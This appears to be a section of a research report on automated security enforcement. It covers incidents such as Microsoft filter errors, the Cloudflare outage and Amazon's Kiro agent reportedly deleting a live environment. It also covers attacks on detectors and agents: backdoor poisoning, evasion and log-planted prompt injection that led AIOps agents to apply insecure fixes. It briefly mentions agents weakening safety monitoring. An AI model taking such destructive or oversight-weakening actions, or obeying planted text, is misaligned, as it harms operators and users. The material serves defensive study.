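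A failure is an AI error in the ordinary sense only if the model misclassified something or chose a bad action. False information and broken software can make any automatic system fail, and they caused two of the best-known cases, the Cloudflare outage of November 2025 and the Microsoft login lockouts of April 2025.

### Mail filters that misclassified legitimate messages

Email filters deliver messages, move them to a spam folder, quarantine them or reject them without anyone reading them first.

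In April 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, began marking genuine mail from the software company Adobe as spam. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, the model flagged the messages because they resembled spam, and messages with links to Adobe's websites were especially likely to be flagged. The day after Microsoft fixed this, Exchange Online began quarantining mail from Gmail accounts. BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) reports that Microsoft again traced the problem to a machine-learning model.

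A mistake like this could easily go unnoticed in an average error rate. Suppose Adobe sends one in every 10,000 legitimate messages that a service receives. If the model flagged all of them, its false positive rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, but a customer waiting for an Adobe document to sign would not receive it for two days. Messages from one sender share links, wording and layout, so a model that misclassifies one of them will probably misclassify many others.

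Two later failures looked much the same to users, but Microsoft attributed them to rules. Microsoft's incident notice, *EX1227432* (2026), describes the February case, and Heaton's *Hotmail spent a weekend refusing mail from domains without DMARC* (2026) describes the November case.

| Began | What happened to legitimate mail | Cause, according to Microsoft | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2025 | Exchange Online marked Adobe mail as spam | Machine-learning model | 2 days 2 hours |
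| 25 April 2025 | Exchange Online quarantined Gmail messages | Machine-learning model | About a week |
| 5 February 2026 | Exchange Online quarantined mail as phishing | Updated rule for web addresses | 7 days 14 hours |
| 6 November 2026 | Outlook.com and Hotmail refused mail from businesses | Updated spam rules | 2 days 17 hours |

In its preliminary February explanation, Microsoft blamed a rule that was meant to catch more sophisticated phishing but also caught ordinary links. Exchange Online uses rules and machine learning together, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts*, but since Microsoft named a rule, there is no good reason to count this as an AI error.

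A fault in Microsoft's unblocking process delayed the reversal of the February blocks. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reports that Microsoft found the fault five days in and had to fix it before releasing more mail. Microsoft eventually delivered the quarantined messages, but a meeting invitation that arrives a week late may come after the meeting.

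In November, the refusals mostly affected senders without a DMARC record, a public setting that tells other mail servers how to treat messages that fail checks on their sender. Microsoft requires this record only from domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer mailboxes. Capstone Technologies Group's *Microsoft Email Security Blocks Legitimate Business Mail Unexpectedly* describes refusals of mail from senders far below that number, and from some domains whose record and related settings worked correctly. The errors were also inconsistent, and a message that bounced once might get through on a second try.

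The harm depended on what the filter did with the message. A recipient can check a spam folder, and Microsoft could release a quarantined message later. But in November its servers returned the mail to the sender, and Windows Central's *That missing Outlook email may never have arrived* points out that recipients had no way to find it. The sender got a notice, though Heaton describes it as full of acronyms and easy to mistake for a glitch. A job applicant with a Hotmail address could have missed an offer without either side knowing why.

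### False alerts that locked users out of Microsoft accounts

On Friday 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs. A refresh token keeps someone logged in without asking for the password again. Microsoft normally logs only metadata about these tokens, because anyone who obtained one might be able to use the account. The company corrected the logging and invalidated the exposed tokens as a precaution.

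That step should have required no more than an extra login from users. But the invalidation procedure also generated alerts in Entra ID Protection, the part of Microsoft's identity service that rates the risk of accounts and logins. The alerts were labelled "leaked credentials", which normally means that a user's password has been found in a collection of stolen passwords. The service automatically blocked the flagged accounts in organisations that had set it to block high-risk accounts, as is common.

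In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes being locked out in this way. The administrator first noticed the problem when Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, would not log in. The organisation's audit log showed that an unfamiliar Microsoft component, MACE Credential Revocation, had invalidated the account's tokens at 05:01 UTC. Another Microsoft process had installed the component in the organisation's directory about a minute earlier.

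Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that users were locked out of their accounts at many organisations. Some of these users log in without a password, which made a leaked password implausible, so administrators suspected that the alerts were false. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed the mistake to TechRadar, whose report, *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, also mentions a customer who was told that a regional outage was to blame, although nobody had reported one.

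Microsoft told customers that the alerts occurred between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April, but the administrator's log dated the event to 05:01 on Saturday 19 April. Since 05:01 falls within the hours Microsoft gave, the simplest explanation is that Microsoft got the date wrong. Office 365 for IT Pros calls the mismatch odd but doesn't explain it. An administrator who searched only Sunday's records would have missed the alerts.

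Users could regain access by resetting their passwords, or administrators could mark the users as safe. Petri recommends checking when the risk rating last changed and clearing only the accounts that this incident affected. Clearing every flagged account at once might also have cleared one that an attacker was using.

Microsoft's own procedure created a false report, and the access policy then locked accounts as its owners had configured it to do. AI was not at fault, although the service also uses learned risk scores. A more accurate risk model would not have prevented the lockouts if the policy locked accounts on a leaked-credentials alert alone. Checking the alert against other evidence might have prevented them, for instance by showing that an account had no password to leak or that thousands of unrelated accounts had been marked as risky in the same few hours.

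Automatic protection can also go wrong when the measurement is accurate but the cause is harmless. In July 2026, plain automation in Exchange Online began isolating mailboxes that exceeded a memory limit, and their owners lost access to email and calendars. According to ThreatCluster's *Microsoft Resolves Exchange Online Mailbox Quarantine Issue* (2026), the extra memory use came from a recent change to Microsoft's own infrastructure. Four days after the problem began, engineers had removed 72% of the excess indexing data that caused it.

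### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's bot-detection model depends on a feature file, a list of traits that the company rebuilds every five minutes and sends to all its machines. On 18 November 2025, a database change made the file too long for the software that reads it. Much of the traffic through Cloudflare's network failed for about three hours, in what Cloudflare called its worst outage since 2019.

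The database, a cluster of machines running a program called ClickHouse, presents its data through tables in a database named "default", but stores it in underlying tables in another database, "r0". Until that morning, users who listed table columns saw only those in "default". At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing permissions so that users could see the underlying tables too. They wanted to control more precisely what each user's queries could do.

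The query that built the feature file looked up every column of a table with a certain name, but it didn't specify a database. After the change, it found a table of that name in both "default" and "r0", so it returned duplicate rows, and each row became another feature in the file.

Cloudflare's bot-detection software reserves memory in advance to save time, so it has a fixed limit of 200 features. It was using about 60, but the faulty file exceeded the limit. The published figures don't quite agree. Cloudflare's post describes the file as having doubled in size, which would mean about 120 features, but it also describes the rows as having "more than" doubled and the features as numbering over 200. If the file started with about 60 features, the count must have more than tripled.

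At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its core proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. In the new proxy, the code that loaded the file could not continue after an error. When the file exceeded the limit, the program crashed, and visitors to customers' sites received an error page without the model evaluating them.

The old proxy kept running but could not calculate bot scores properly, so it gave every request a score of zero. Normal scores start at 1, and low ones indicate a bot. A rule that blocked scores below 30 would therefore have blocked every visitor it applied to. A rule that blocked only a score of 1 would have blocked nobody, including real bots. Customers on the old proxy whose rules did not use bot scores saw no effect.

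### Why it looked like an attack

Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file only when it ran on a part that already had the new permissions. Cloudflare's distribution system sent each file, good or bad, to the whole network within minutes. Traffic therefore failed, recovered and failed again. This pattern is unusual for an internal error and resembles an attacker starting and stopping a flood of traffic.

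Two other things made an attack seem likely. Cloudflare had recently faced a run of very large floods from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices, and engineers wondered in their internal chat whether this was another. Then the company's status page, which is hosted entirely outside its network, also went down, so some engineers suspected an attack on both. The timing was a coincidence. Once every part of the cluster had the new permissions, every new file was bad and the errors became constant.

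| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permissions change |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customers' traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two affected services to the older proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the creation and distribution of new files |
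| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Cloudflare's post gives two start times, 11:20 in its opening and 11:28 in its timeline. According to the timeline, an automated test detected the problem within three minutes, but the team took over two hours to identify the cause and then another 53 minutes to restore most traffic. During those two hours, engineers worked on the first symptom they had seen, errors in a storage service that other Cloudflare products rely on. They tried redirecting traffic and limiting accounts. They spent the last two and a half hours restarting services that had got into a bad state and handling the surge of returning traffic.

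The crash also stopped people from passing other access controls. Most new logins to Cloudflare Access, which companies use to control who can reach their internal applications, failed from the start until about 13:05, though existing sessions continued. Access failed closed, so employees were locked out but nobody got into an application without authorisation. Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human, also failed to load. Cloudflare's own login page uses Turnstile, so most customers could not log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings. A shop whose blocking rule was turning away real visitors might have been unable to switch the rule off.

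A company that bypassed Cloudflare to get its site back would have lost Cloudflare's protection, and might have left the bypass in place. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask themselves afterwards, such as which emergency routing changes they had made, who had approved them, whether anyone planned to reverse them, and whether employees had shifted work to personal devices or unapproved services.

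The model contributed to the outage because its features had to be kept current. To do this, Cloudflare had built a channel that could change every machine in its network within minutes. The company trusted files on that channel because its own systems had made them, though it has since changed how it handles them. The model's judgement was not at fault, so no test of its accuracy would have predicted the outage. Cloudflare's post also doesn't suggest that AI wrote the faulty query. The outage lasted three hours, about a third of the yearly downtime that 99.9% availability allows.

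Gmail had a failure of the opposite kind on 24 January 2026. According to Google (2026), spam checks failed at a high rate for 4 hours and 53 minutes. Gmail delivered affected messages with a banner warning that it had not scanned them for spam. The system failed open, meaning it let traffic through when the check broke. Users still received their mail but lost some protection. That is probably the better trade-off for personal email, but it would be a poor one for a gateway in front of a payroll database.

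### Agents that chose a damaging action

The most disputed case involves Kiro, an Amazon AI coding tool that can make changes on its own. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, went down in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing Amazon employees, that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes and that the tool had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper put the interruption at 13 hours. Amazon confirmed to Reuters that a cost-management feature had gone down.

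Amazon denies that AI caused the disruption. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, the set of permissions that determines what a person or program may change. The company describes the disruption as brief and "extremely limited", and says it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

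The two accounts mostly address different questions. The role explains how the tool was able to delete a live system, but not why deletion seemed a suitable repair. Amazon's published statement doesn't address the second question. Amazon argues that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual change. That is true of the permissions, but an engineer fixing a small fault would usually look for something less drastic first. If the employees' account is right, the agent made a poor choice and the permissions let it take effect. The evidence for that choice comes from unnamed employees and an internal review, so outsiders can't check it.

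Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, according to those familiar with the case, but the tool had inherited the elevated permissions of the engineer using it. The access controls did not enforce the approval requirement. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

Sources differ on whether this was an AI failure. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, classifies it as an AI incident because the tool's autonomous actions were central. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to take the monitor's contents as its official view. The entry also counts at least two outages. An employee quoted by The Decoder, a news site that covers AI,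 called them "small but entirely foreseeable", and other employees linked the second to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false".

Another Amazon case has a clearer cause. After reports in March 2026 about outages of its shopping site, Amazon said publicly that one incident had involved AI tools. According to Fortune (2026), an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The agent treated an old page as current, and the engineer trusted its answer and made the change. By Amazon's own account, AI was partly at fault, along with the people who had not updated the wiki.

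Neither Amazon agent was enforcing network policy, but an agent that manages firewall rules would also hold powerful permissions and choose among mild and drastic actions. In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. It is harder to find cases where an operator has confirmed that a language-model agent wrongly cut users off from a network, but that may only be because few operators have given agents this power, or because those who have don't publish their mistakes.

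### Outages that people blamed on AI

In November 2026, several large American services failed within about a week. Customers had trouble with JPMorgan Chase's banking services, United Airlines delayed flights, the Federal Aviation Administration halted departures across the country, and Microsoft's email went down. Many people online concluded that AI agents had gone out of control. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems that can write and change code could be contributing.

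Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports that Chase blamed its failure on an internal software bug and that the FAA blamed its own on a flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment. Experts saw no sign that the failures were connected or that anyone had used AI to hack the systems.

AI may have contributed indirectly to some of the outages. Models now find security flaws very quickly, so organisations have to fix far more of them in a hurry. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) traces some of the outages to patches that went wrong during this rush. In those cases, AI helped create the workload, but people or conventional software deployed the faulty change.

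Microsoft's outage on 12 November is a useful comparison because automation made it worse even though no AI made a decision. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden defect in Windows that affected the gateway servers for Exchange Online. Planned maintenance had left fewer servers available, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft considers that combination normal, but the defect made servers stop responding under the load.

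The service then automatically moved traffic away from the failed servers. *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage* (Noureen, 2026) lists this automated failover among the causes. Failover usually protects users because working servers take over from a broken one, but if those servers have the same defect and are already busy, the extra traffic can bring them down too. Walker quotes Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, who describes such cascades as a decades-old problem and compares them to a broken traffic light that sends cars into the surrounding streets until the whole area gridlocks.

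### What the incident record leaves out

Public incident records include failures but not successes. Fong-Jones's remark about outages, "No one notices when things go right", applies equally to blocks. Exchange Online's model wrongly flagged Adobe mail for 50 hours, but Microsoft hasn't published how many messages the model judged correctly in that time, or how many wrong decisions a simpler filter would have made. Microsoft attributed two of the four mail cases to a model and two to rules. This doesn't mean models and rules are equally reliable, because the number of decisions each made is unknown.

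Even the number of people affected is usually missing. Expert Insights notes that Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the February 2026 quarantines affected. Microsoft also did not disclose how many mailboxes it wrongly isolated in July. In its statement on the Entra lockouts, it said it had logged tokens for "a small percentage of users", which could be many people and isn't a count of blocked accounts.

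Small errors are rarely published. If a mistaken containment disconnects one laptop for an hour, it probably leads to a help-desk ticket. If a shop's rule turns away one customer in a thousand, most of those customers will buy elsewhere without reporting it. Defender would still make some wrong containments if it met Microsoft's 99% precision target, but they might be scattered across so many organisations that none of them sees a pattern. The public record therefore over-represents failures that hit many people at once, which are often failures of shared software or data, and it could make a model's individual misjudgements look rarer than they are.

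Operators also control much of the evidence. During the November 2026 mail refusals, senders first had to work out for themselves what was happening. Capstone Technologies Group, drawing on reporting from those days, found no service notice or incident number. Microsoft later logged the incident. Heaton points out that only administrators of its business service can read the notice, although a university posted a public copy. Microsoft put the start at 18:00 UK time on 6 November, but the email security firm MailRoute recorded its first refusals on 5 November.

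Microsoft appears often in these cases partly because it numbers its incidents and explains many of them to customers. Another provider could correct a faulty filter without publishing anything, so the number of published incidents is a poor way to compare companies.

An organisation's own measurements can miss a wrong block too. After the Entra lockout, the administrator at Office 365 for IT Pros checked a Microsoft count of logins blocked by access policies over the previous 29 days. The count was zero, even though the service had just locked the administrator out. The block may have come through a mechanism that this count doesn't cover.

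Larger tallies are hard to interpret. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products for controlling AI systems, so it has an interest in a high number, and the count doesn't give a failure rate without the total number of agent actions. Different measures can also show opposite trends. Downdetector, a site where people report service problems, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the week to 16 November 2026, its highest weekly total in a year. But Walker reports that it recorded three major outages over the 30 days to that point, when five would have been typical.

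## Can an attacker turn automatic enforcement against the network it protects?

The failures in the previous section were accidents, but an attacker can try to cause similar ones by provoking wrong blocks, disguising malicious traffic, corrupting the data a model learns from, or planting text for a language-model agent to read. Researchers have reported success rates of 90% or more for each of these except provoking wrong blocks. Most of the tests took place in laboratories, though, and some of the disguised traffic could never exist on a real network.

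### Provoking wrong blocks

If a company's defences cut people off automatically, an attacker may be able to take the company offline without breaking in. The attacker sends traffic that looks like an attack and makes it appear to come from the victim. To do this, the attacker must control something the system uses as evidence about someone else, such as an easily faked network address.

The idea of attacking a network with false alarms is old. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes "alert flooding", in which an attacker sends packets that imitate intrusion attempts until analysts can no longer pick out the real ones. *APHRODITE*, a design for reducing false positives, adds that the flood can hide a real attack. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* describes a "nuisance" attacker who keeps raising alarms so that administrators will ignore them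 or switch them off. In all these accounts, false alarms mainly burden the staff who read them, but when a model acts without human approval, each false alarm cuts off a user before anyone has read it.

Some of the systems described earlier seem vulnerable to this. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' formula, a user whose reading for recent denials is above 0.5 fails even if every other risk reading is zero. If the system counts failed requests from anyone who types the user's name, a stranger can lock that user out. In the cloned-certificate test by Roy and colleagues, the system revoked the copied certificate and isolated the sessions it had flagged. The genuine drone was using an identical certificate, so it probably lost its connection too. This is a sensible response to a theft, but it lets a thief knock the owner off the network by using the copy carelessly enough to be flagged.

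*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) notes that some detectors drop only the suspicious packets, because blocking a shared address also blocks innocent users.

Measured success rates are hard to find, so it's unclear how often an attacker could cause a current product to block legitimate users or devices. The best protection is to count only authenticated evidence against a user or device. Rose and colleagues advise identifying devices by credentials issued by the organisation, because an attacker can fake a hardware address. Such credentials don't help if the attacker has stolen them, or on a public website where visitors have none.

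A severe action should also require evidence from an independent source. APHRODITE compares each alarm with the output of the service under attack. A successful attack usually makes that output unusual, so an alarm is probably false if the output is normal. An attacker can easily imitate the start of an attack, but making the server respond as if the attack had worked is harder. But the check comes after a real attack has begun to succeed, so it is better suited to deciding whether to isolate a server than whether to drop a packet.

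### Shaping traffic so that the model misses it

Attackers control their own traffic, but to disguise it well they also need to know which versions go undetected. When a system blocks traffic automatically, they can learn this by seeing which versions get through. A system that only raises alerts gives outsiders no such feedback.

Liu and colleagues tested how well an attacker can evade detection using this feedback. Their software altered malicious traffic to resemble ordinary traffic. It had no information about the detector's model or training data, only whether the detector had blocked each attempt. It evaded six machine-learning detectors across 80 attack scenarios, succeeding more than 96.65% of the time, even though some of the detectors used methods designed to resist evasion. All six classified traffic by statistical patterns such as packet sizes and timing, not contents, so the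 result doesn't carry over to systems that also check the device or the user's identity.

Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence than most evasion studies because they changed actual packets and required the attack to keep working. Many researchers change only the table of numbers that a model receives. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, checked whether such changes were possible. For example, a connection can't use two transport protocols at once. With some attack methods, up to 80.3% of the altered records broke rules of this kind. Once the researchers removed the impossible records, the measured severity of most attacks fell by between 52% and almost 100%.

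Grini and colleagues used NSL-KDD, a benchmark based on traffic from the late 1990s, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about a modern network. Their filter was also lenient, because it checked that the numbers in a record were consistent with each other but not that anyone could send packets that produce them. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that evasive changes lost some of their effect when the researchers saved the traffic as packets and read it back.

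Newer studies are more careful about this. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) keeps packet counts as whole numbers and leaves protocols unchanged, but warns that its altered flows may still be impossible to send. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, treats similar results as a weakness of the model, not as proof that real traffic could exploit it. A high evasion rate is therefore worrying only if the researchers sent the traffic or at least built it from packets.

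Operators can make it harder for attackers to practice against the detector. In the design by Rose and colleagues, internal resources accept connections only from authenticated clients, and outsiders may be unable to find those resources, so they get no useful responses from them. A public web shop has to respond to strangers, so it needs evidence that an attacker can't change by reshaping packets. Defender helps here by combining alerts from devices, accounts and email, because disguising traffic doesn't hide an unusual command on a laptop.

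### Corrupting what the model learns

A model that learns what is normal from recent activity can learn to treat an attacker's activity as normal. Suppose an attacker has the password of an HR employee who opens 20 to 30 records a day. A sudden jump to 100 would stand out, but a model that updates its baseline every week might accept a slow climb to the same number.

Most experiments study a more precise form of corruption, the backdoor. The attacker adds or changes a small amount of training data so that the model learns to associate an unusual feature, the trigger, with harmless traffic. The trained model works normally except that it lets through attacks that carry the trigger.

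In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) implanted backdoors by changing as little as 0.001% of the training data. At that rate, altering 100 flows would be enough to poison a day's traffic from the example network, which has 10 million flows a day. They trained a neural network on the 2018 benchmark that Campos also used and tested four common types of attack. Timing-based triggers worked almost every time, even with very little poisoned data, and the model's accuracy on clean traffic hardly changed.

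Other results suggest the attacker may need to poison more of the training data. *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025), which covers connected and industrial devices, reports a 97% success rate for a backdoor after 2% of the training data was poisoned. That 2% share is 2,000 times the 0.001% that was enough for Spelter and colleagues. However, the attacker in the 2025 study could not change the labels, and the studies differ in other ways, so neither figure is a general minimum.

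The hardest part of planting a backdoor may be getting access to the training data. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) assumes an attacker who can insert the trigger and change the label from malicious to benign. That could happen if a company trained its model on a tampered public dataset, or if the attacker bribed someone at an outside labelling firm. According to the paper, researchers consider backdoors difficult to plant in intrusion detectors.

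Frequent automatic retraining gives an attacker more opportunities to corrupt the model, especially if the system labels new data with its own past decisions. An attack that the model once allowed could then become a training example of normal traffic. Testing a new version in shadow mode wouldn't reliably catch a backdoor, because a backdoored model misbehaves only on traffic that contains the trigger. People who review alerts have no reason to look at the flows that such a model allows.

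To find the trigger in a poisoned model, Spelter and colleagues train a second model on a small set of trusted data, then change one feature at a time and measure how differently the two models respond. They need the second model because clean models are also very sensitive to some features. In one test, the poisoned feature ranked only 21st when they examined the suspect model alone, but first after the comparison. In another, it came second, just behind an unpoisoned feature, so the separation is less clear than the paper's word "unambiguous" implies. Once engineers know the trigger, they can remove the poisoned records and retrain.

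Checking that training records are authentic isn't always enough. Nassiri attacked models that classify traffic by referring to a set of labelled examples, by choosing which genuine, unmodified flows went into that set. Every record would have passed an authenticity check, so someone also has to control how the system selects its examples.

### Planting text that an agent reads as instructions

Security logs contain text written by strangers. A web server records the address each visitor requests and the name their browser sends, and a failed login may leave whatever username the person typed. Support tickets are even easier to write to. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a cloud provider should record such text faithfully, and that doing so passes an attacker's words to any language model that reads the log. An attacker can do this without an account if a public service logs their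 requests.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, planted text in artificial attack logs and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They tried four kinds of text on three tasks, with 120 malicious entries for each combination. The table shows the success rate of whichever kind worked best.

| Task | No defence | Prompt marks log text as untrusted | Also filters suspicious words | Marks text as untrusted and limits answers to a fixed list |
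|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the event | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise the incident | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

Averaged over all tasks and texts, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with the fixed list. This average makes the defences look more effective than they are, because it includes texts that almost never worked, and a real attacker would use the best one. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a label. False claims of authority and text that imitated the log's structure worked much more often.

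The model in this test only gave advice. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems, some of which can carry out the repairs themselves. The attacker had no login or inside knowledge and could use only the application's public interface. The attacker planted text that gave a plausible but false explanation for errors and suggested a repair that would weaken security, such as returning to an older program version with known flaws.

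The researchers ran 180 trials across three demonstration applications, two agent designs and two models. The agent chose the attacker's repair in 90% of them. The rate was 84% with GPT-4.1 and 96% with the older GPT-4o. Today's models may resist better, but the researchers tested none of them. When the researchers used ten standard injection texts instead, none succeeded, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in about 54% of runs. An operator who tests an agent only with well-known injection texts could therefore greatly overestimate how well it resists attack.

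When an agent acts without human approval, a false diagnosis leads directly to a change on the network. A reviewer might catch the false diagnosis, but the agents often added true details about the system to the attacker's explanation, which made it more convincing.

Pasquini and colleagues then replaced text from outsiders with neutral labels before the agent read the logs. When they repeated their attacks, none worked. This is the most encouraging result for any of the defences, but it has two limits. The defender has to catalogue every kind of log entry that can contain outside text, and an attacker could use any kind left out. The researchers also found that agents rarely need this text to diagnose faults, but this is less likely to hold for a security agent, because it needs the text of a web request to detect an attack hidden there.

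Another approach is to limit what the agent can do. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system in which the model can choose only from a closed list of actions, and ordinary software builds the command and checks each part of it. This stops an attacker from getting the agent to run an arbitrary command, but the agent can still choose the wrong action from the list, as happened in Pandey and Bhujang's tests with fixed answers. If "isolate device" is an option, planted text might lead the agent to isolate a healthy server.

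An attacker who already controls some machines can falsify measurements as well as text. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that such an attacker can drop, delay, replay or alter the reports a defence relies on, and change some of the past logs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing the events a source sent with those that arrived, and checking whether one source supplies most of the evidence. Its example is a coding agent, but the second check could also stop one compromised machine from getting another user's account disabled.

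### Tricked agents and stolen keys

Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick a software agent, and noted that the agent may face weaker login requirements than a human administrator. It might need only an API key, a secret string that a program sends with its requests, while a person would also need a second login factor. An attacker who obtains the agent's credentials can impersonate it.

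Stronger login requirements for the agent would help against a stolen key but not against an attacker who tricks the agent, because a tricked agent logs in with its own valid credentials and makes a change it is allowed to make. Rose and colleagues called this possibility theoretical, and Pasquini and colleagues have since shown it in practice. Their attackers never had to log in, because the agent followed guidance from log entries that any visitor could create. An organisation that requires two login factors from its administrators should be at least as strict about whose text can direct an agent with the same powers.

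### Separate rights to deny and to allow

An operator who can't rule out that an attacker will mislead an agent can limit what one misled agent can do. Agentic-ZTA lets each core agent deny a request but not allow one, so Roy and colleagues argue that a compromised agent can never grant access alone.

Suppose access requires approval from all three core agents, and planted text has a 20% chance of reversing each agent's verdict, independently. An attacker whom all three should refuse gets in only if all three verdicts are reversed, which has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of happening. A legitimate user is refused if at least one verdict is reversed, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The design protects secrecy but makes legitimate access easier to block. That may be right for classified files, but denial may do more harm than a leak when a drone loses its command server during a mission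 or a doctor can't open a patient's records.

The agents also aren't independent, because they share one model. Text that misleads one may well mislead the rest. If they always failed together, the chance of wrongly granting access would rise from 0.8% to 20%. Giving the agents different models or separate sources of evidence would help.

The score leaves another opening, because each agent reports its own confidence and the formula uses it as a weight. Suppose three honest agents each give a trust score of 0.80 with a confidence of 0.70. The request should fail at the high-sensitivity threshold of 0.85. A compromised supporting agent that reports 1.00 for both changes the result:

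T = (3 × 0.70 × 0.80 + 1.00 × 1.00) / (3 × 0.70 + 1.00) = 2.68 / 3.10 = 0.86

The request now passes. The compromised agent couldn't have overruled a core agent's denial, but it changed the outcome of a borderline case, so "never" is too strong. An operator could prevent this by fixing the weights in advance.

The policy engine agent is a bigger exception. It issues the access token and chooses which agents to consult, and in both of Roy and colleagues' worked examples it called only two of the three core agents. If an attacker controlled it, the other agents might be unable to block access unless separate software checked their decisions before the token was issued. Rose and colleagues similarly warn that an attacker who took over the policy administrator could open access that nobody approved. They recommend monitoring both components and logging every change to their configuration.

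An agent's power to deny requests also needs limits. Refusing one request does much less damage than revoking a certificate, yet in the cloned-certificate case a single core agent's denial led to both. An operator could let any agent refuse a request but require a second, independent source before the system revokes a credential or isolates a device. The operator could also cap the number of blocks. An attacker who fooled one agent would then cause a failed request rather than take the victim offline for a day.

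## What goes wrong when several automatic controllers share one network?

Two automatic controllers can each make a sound decision and together leave users with a worse connection or none, even without an attacker, a bug or an inaccurate model. Telecom networks are a good place to study this problem because their operators already run many control loops side by side. Some adjust radio cells, some choose routes through the transport network behind the cells, and some assign computing power in the cloud.

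3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards, divides a control loop into monitoring, analytics, decision and execution, which engineers also call monitor, analyse, plan and execute. An energy-saving loop might count the users on each cell, find a nearly empty cell, work out which neighbour could take its users, and switch the nearly empty cell off. The loop then starts again with a new count, which reflects both its own action and whatever the other loops did in the meantime.

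### How much operators automate

3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* rates a network by the tasks people have handed over to it. "Awareness" means collecting and watching data, and "intent" means turning the operator's goals into detailed instructions.

| Level | System alone | People and system together | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | Everything |
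| 1 | – | Execution, awareness | Analysis, decision, intent |
| 2 | Execution | Awareness, analysis | Decision, intent |
| 3 | Execution, awareness | Analysis, decision | Intent |
| 4 | Execution, awareness, analysis, decision | Intent | – |
| 5 | Everything | – | – |

At every level, even Level 5, a decision that a person has reviewed overrides the system's. The industry association TM Forum has a similar scale. Its *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) describes Level 3 as machines helping people decide, and Level 4 as the network making decisions itself.

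According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, TM Forum places most operators between Levels 2 and 3 in its March 2026 report. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% rated their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. These are the best recent figures, but respondents were rating their own employers, and TM Forum found its own assessment tool too subjective.

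Other estimates are lower. TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence* reports that more than two-thirds of operators have not passed Level 2 and that most expect to reach Level 4 around 2030. Accenture, a consulting firm, puts 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, which contradicts TM Forum's estimate. All three sources agree that the typical operator is well short of Level 4, although some have reached it in parts of their networks.

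Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, reports that operators are deploying language-model agents to analyse data, identify faults and recommend actions, and that letting them act without people is a longer-term ambition. Narrower automation already makes changes on a large scale. T-Mobile's technology chief said its network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep customers connected during a winter storm in January 2026.

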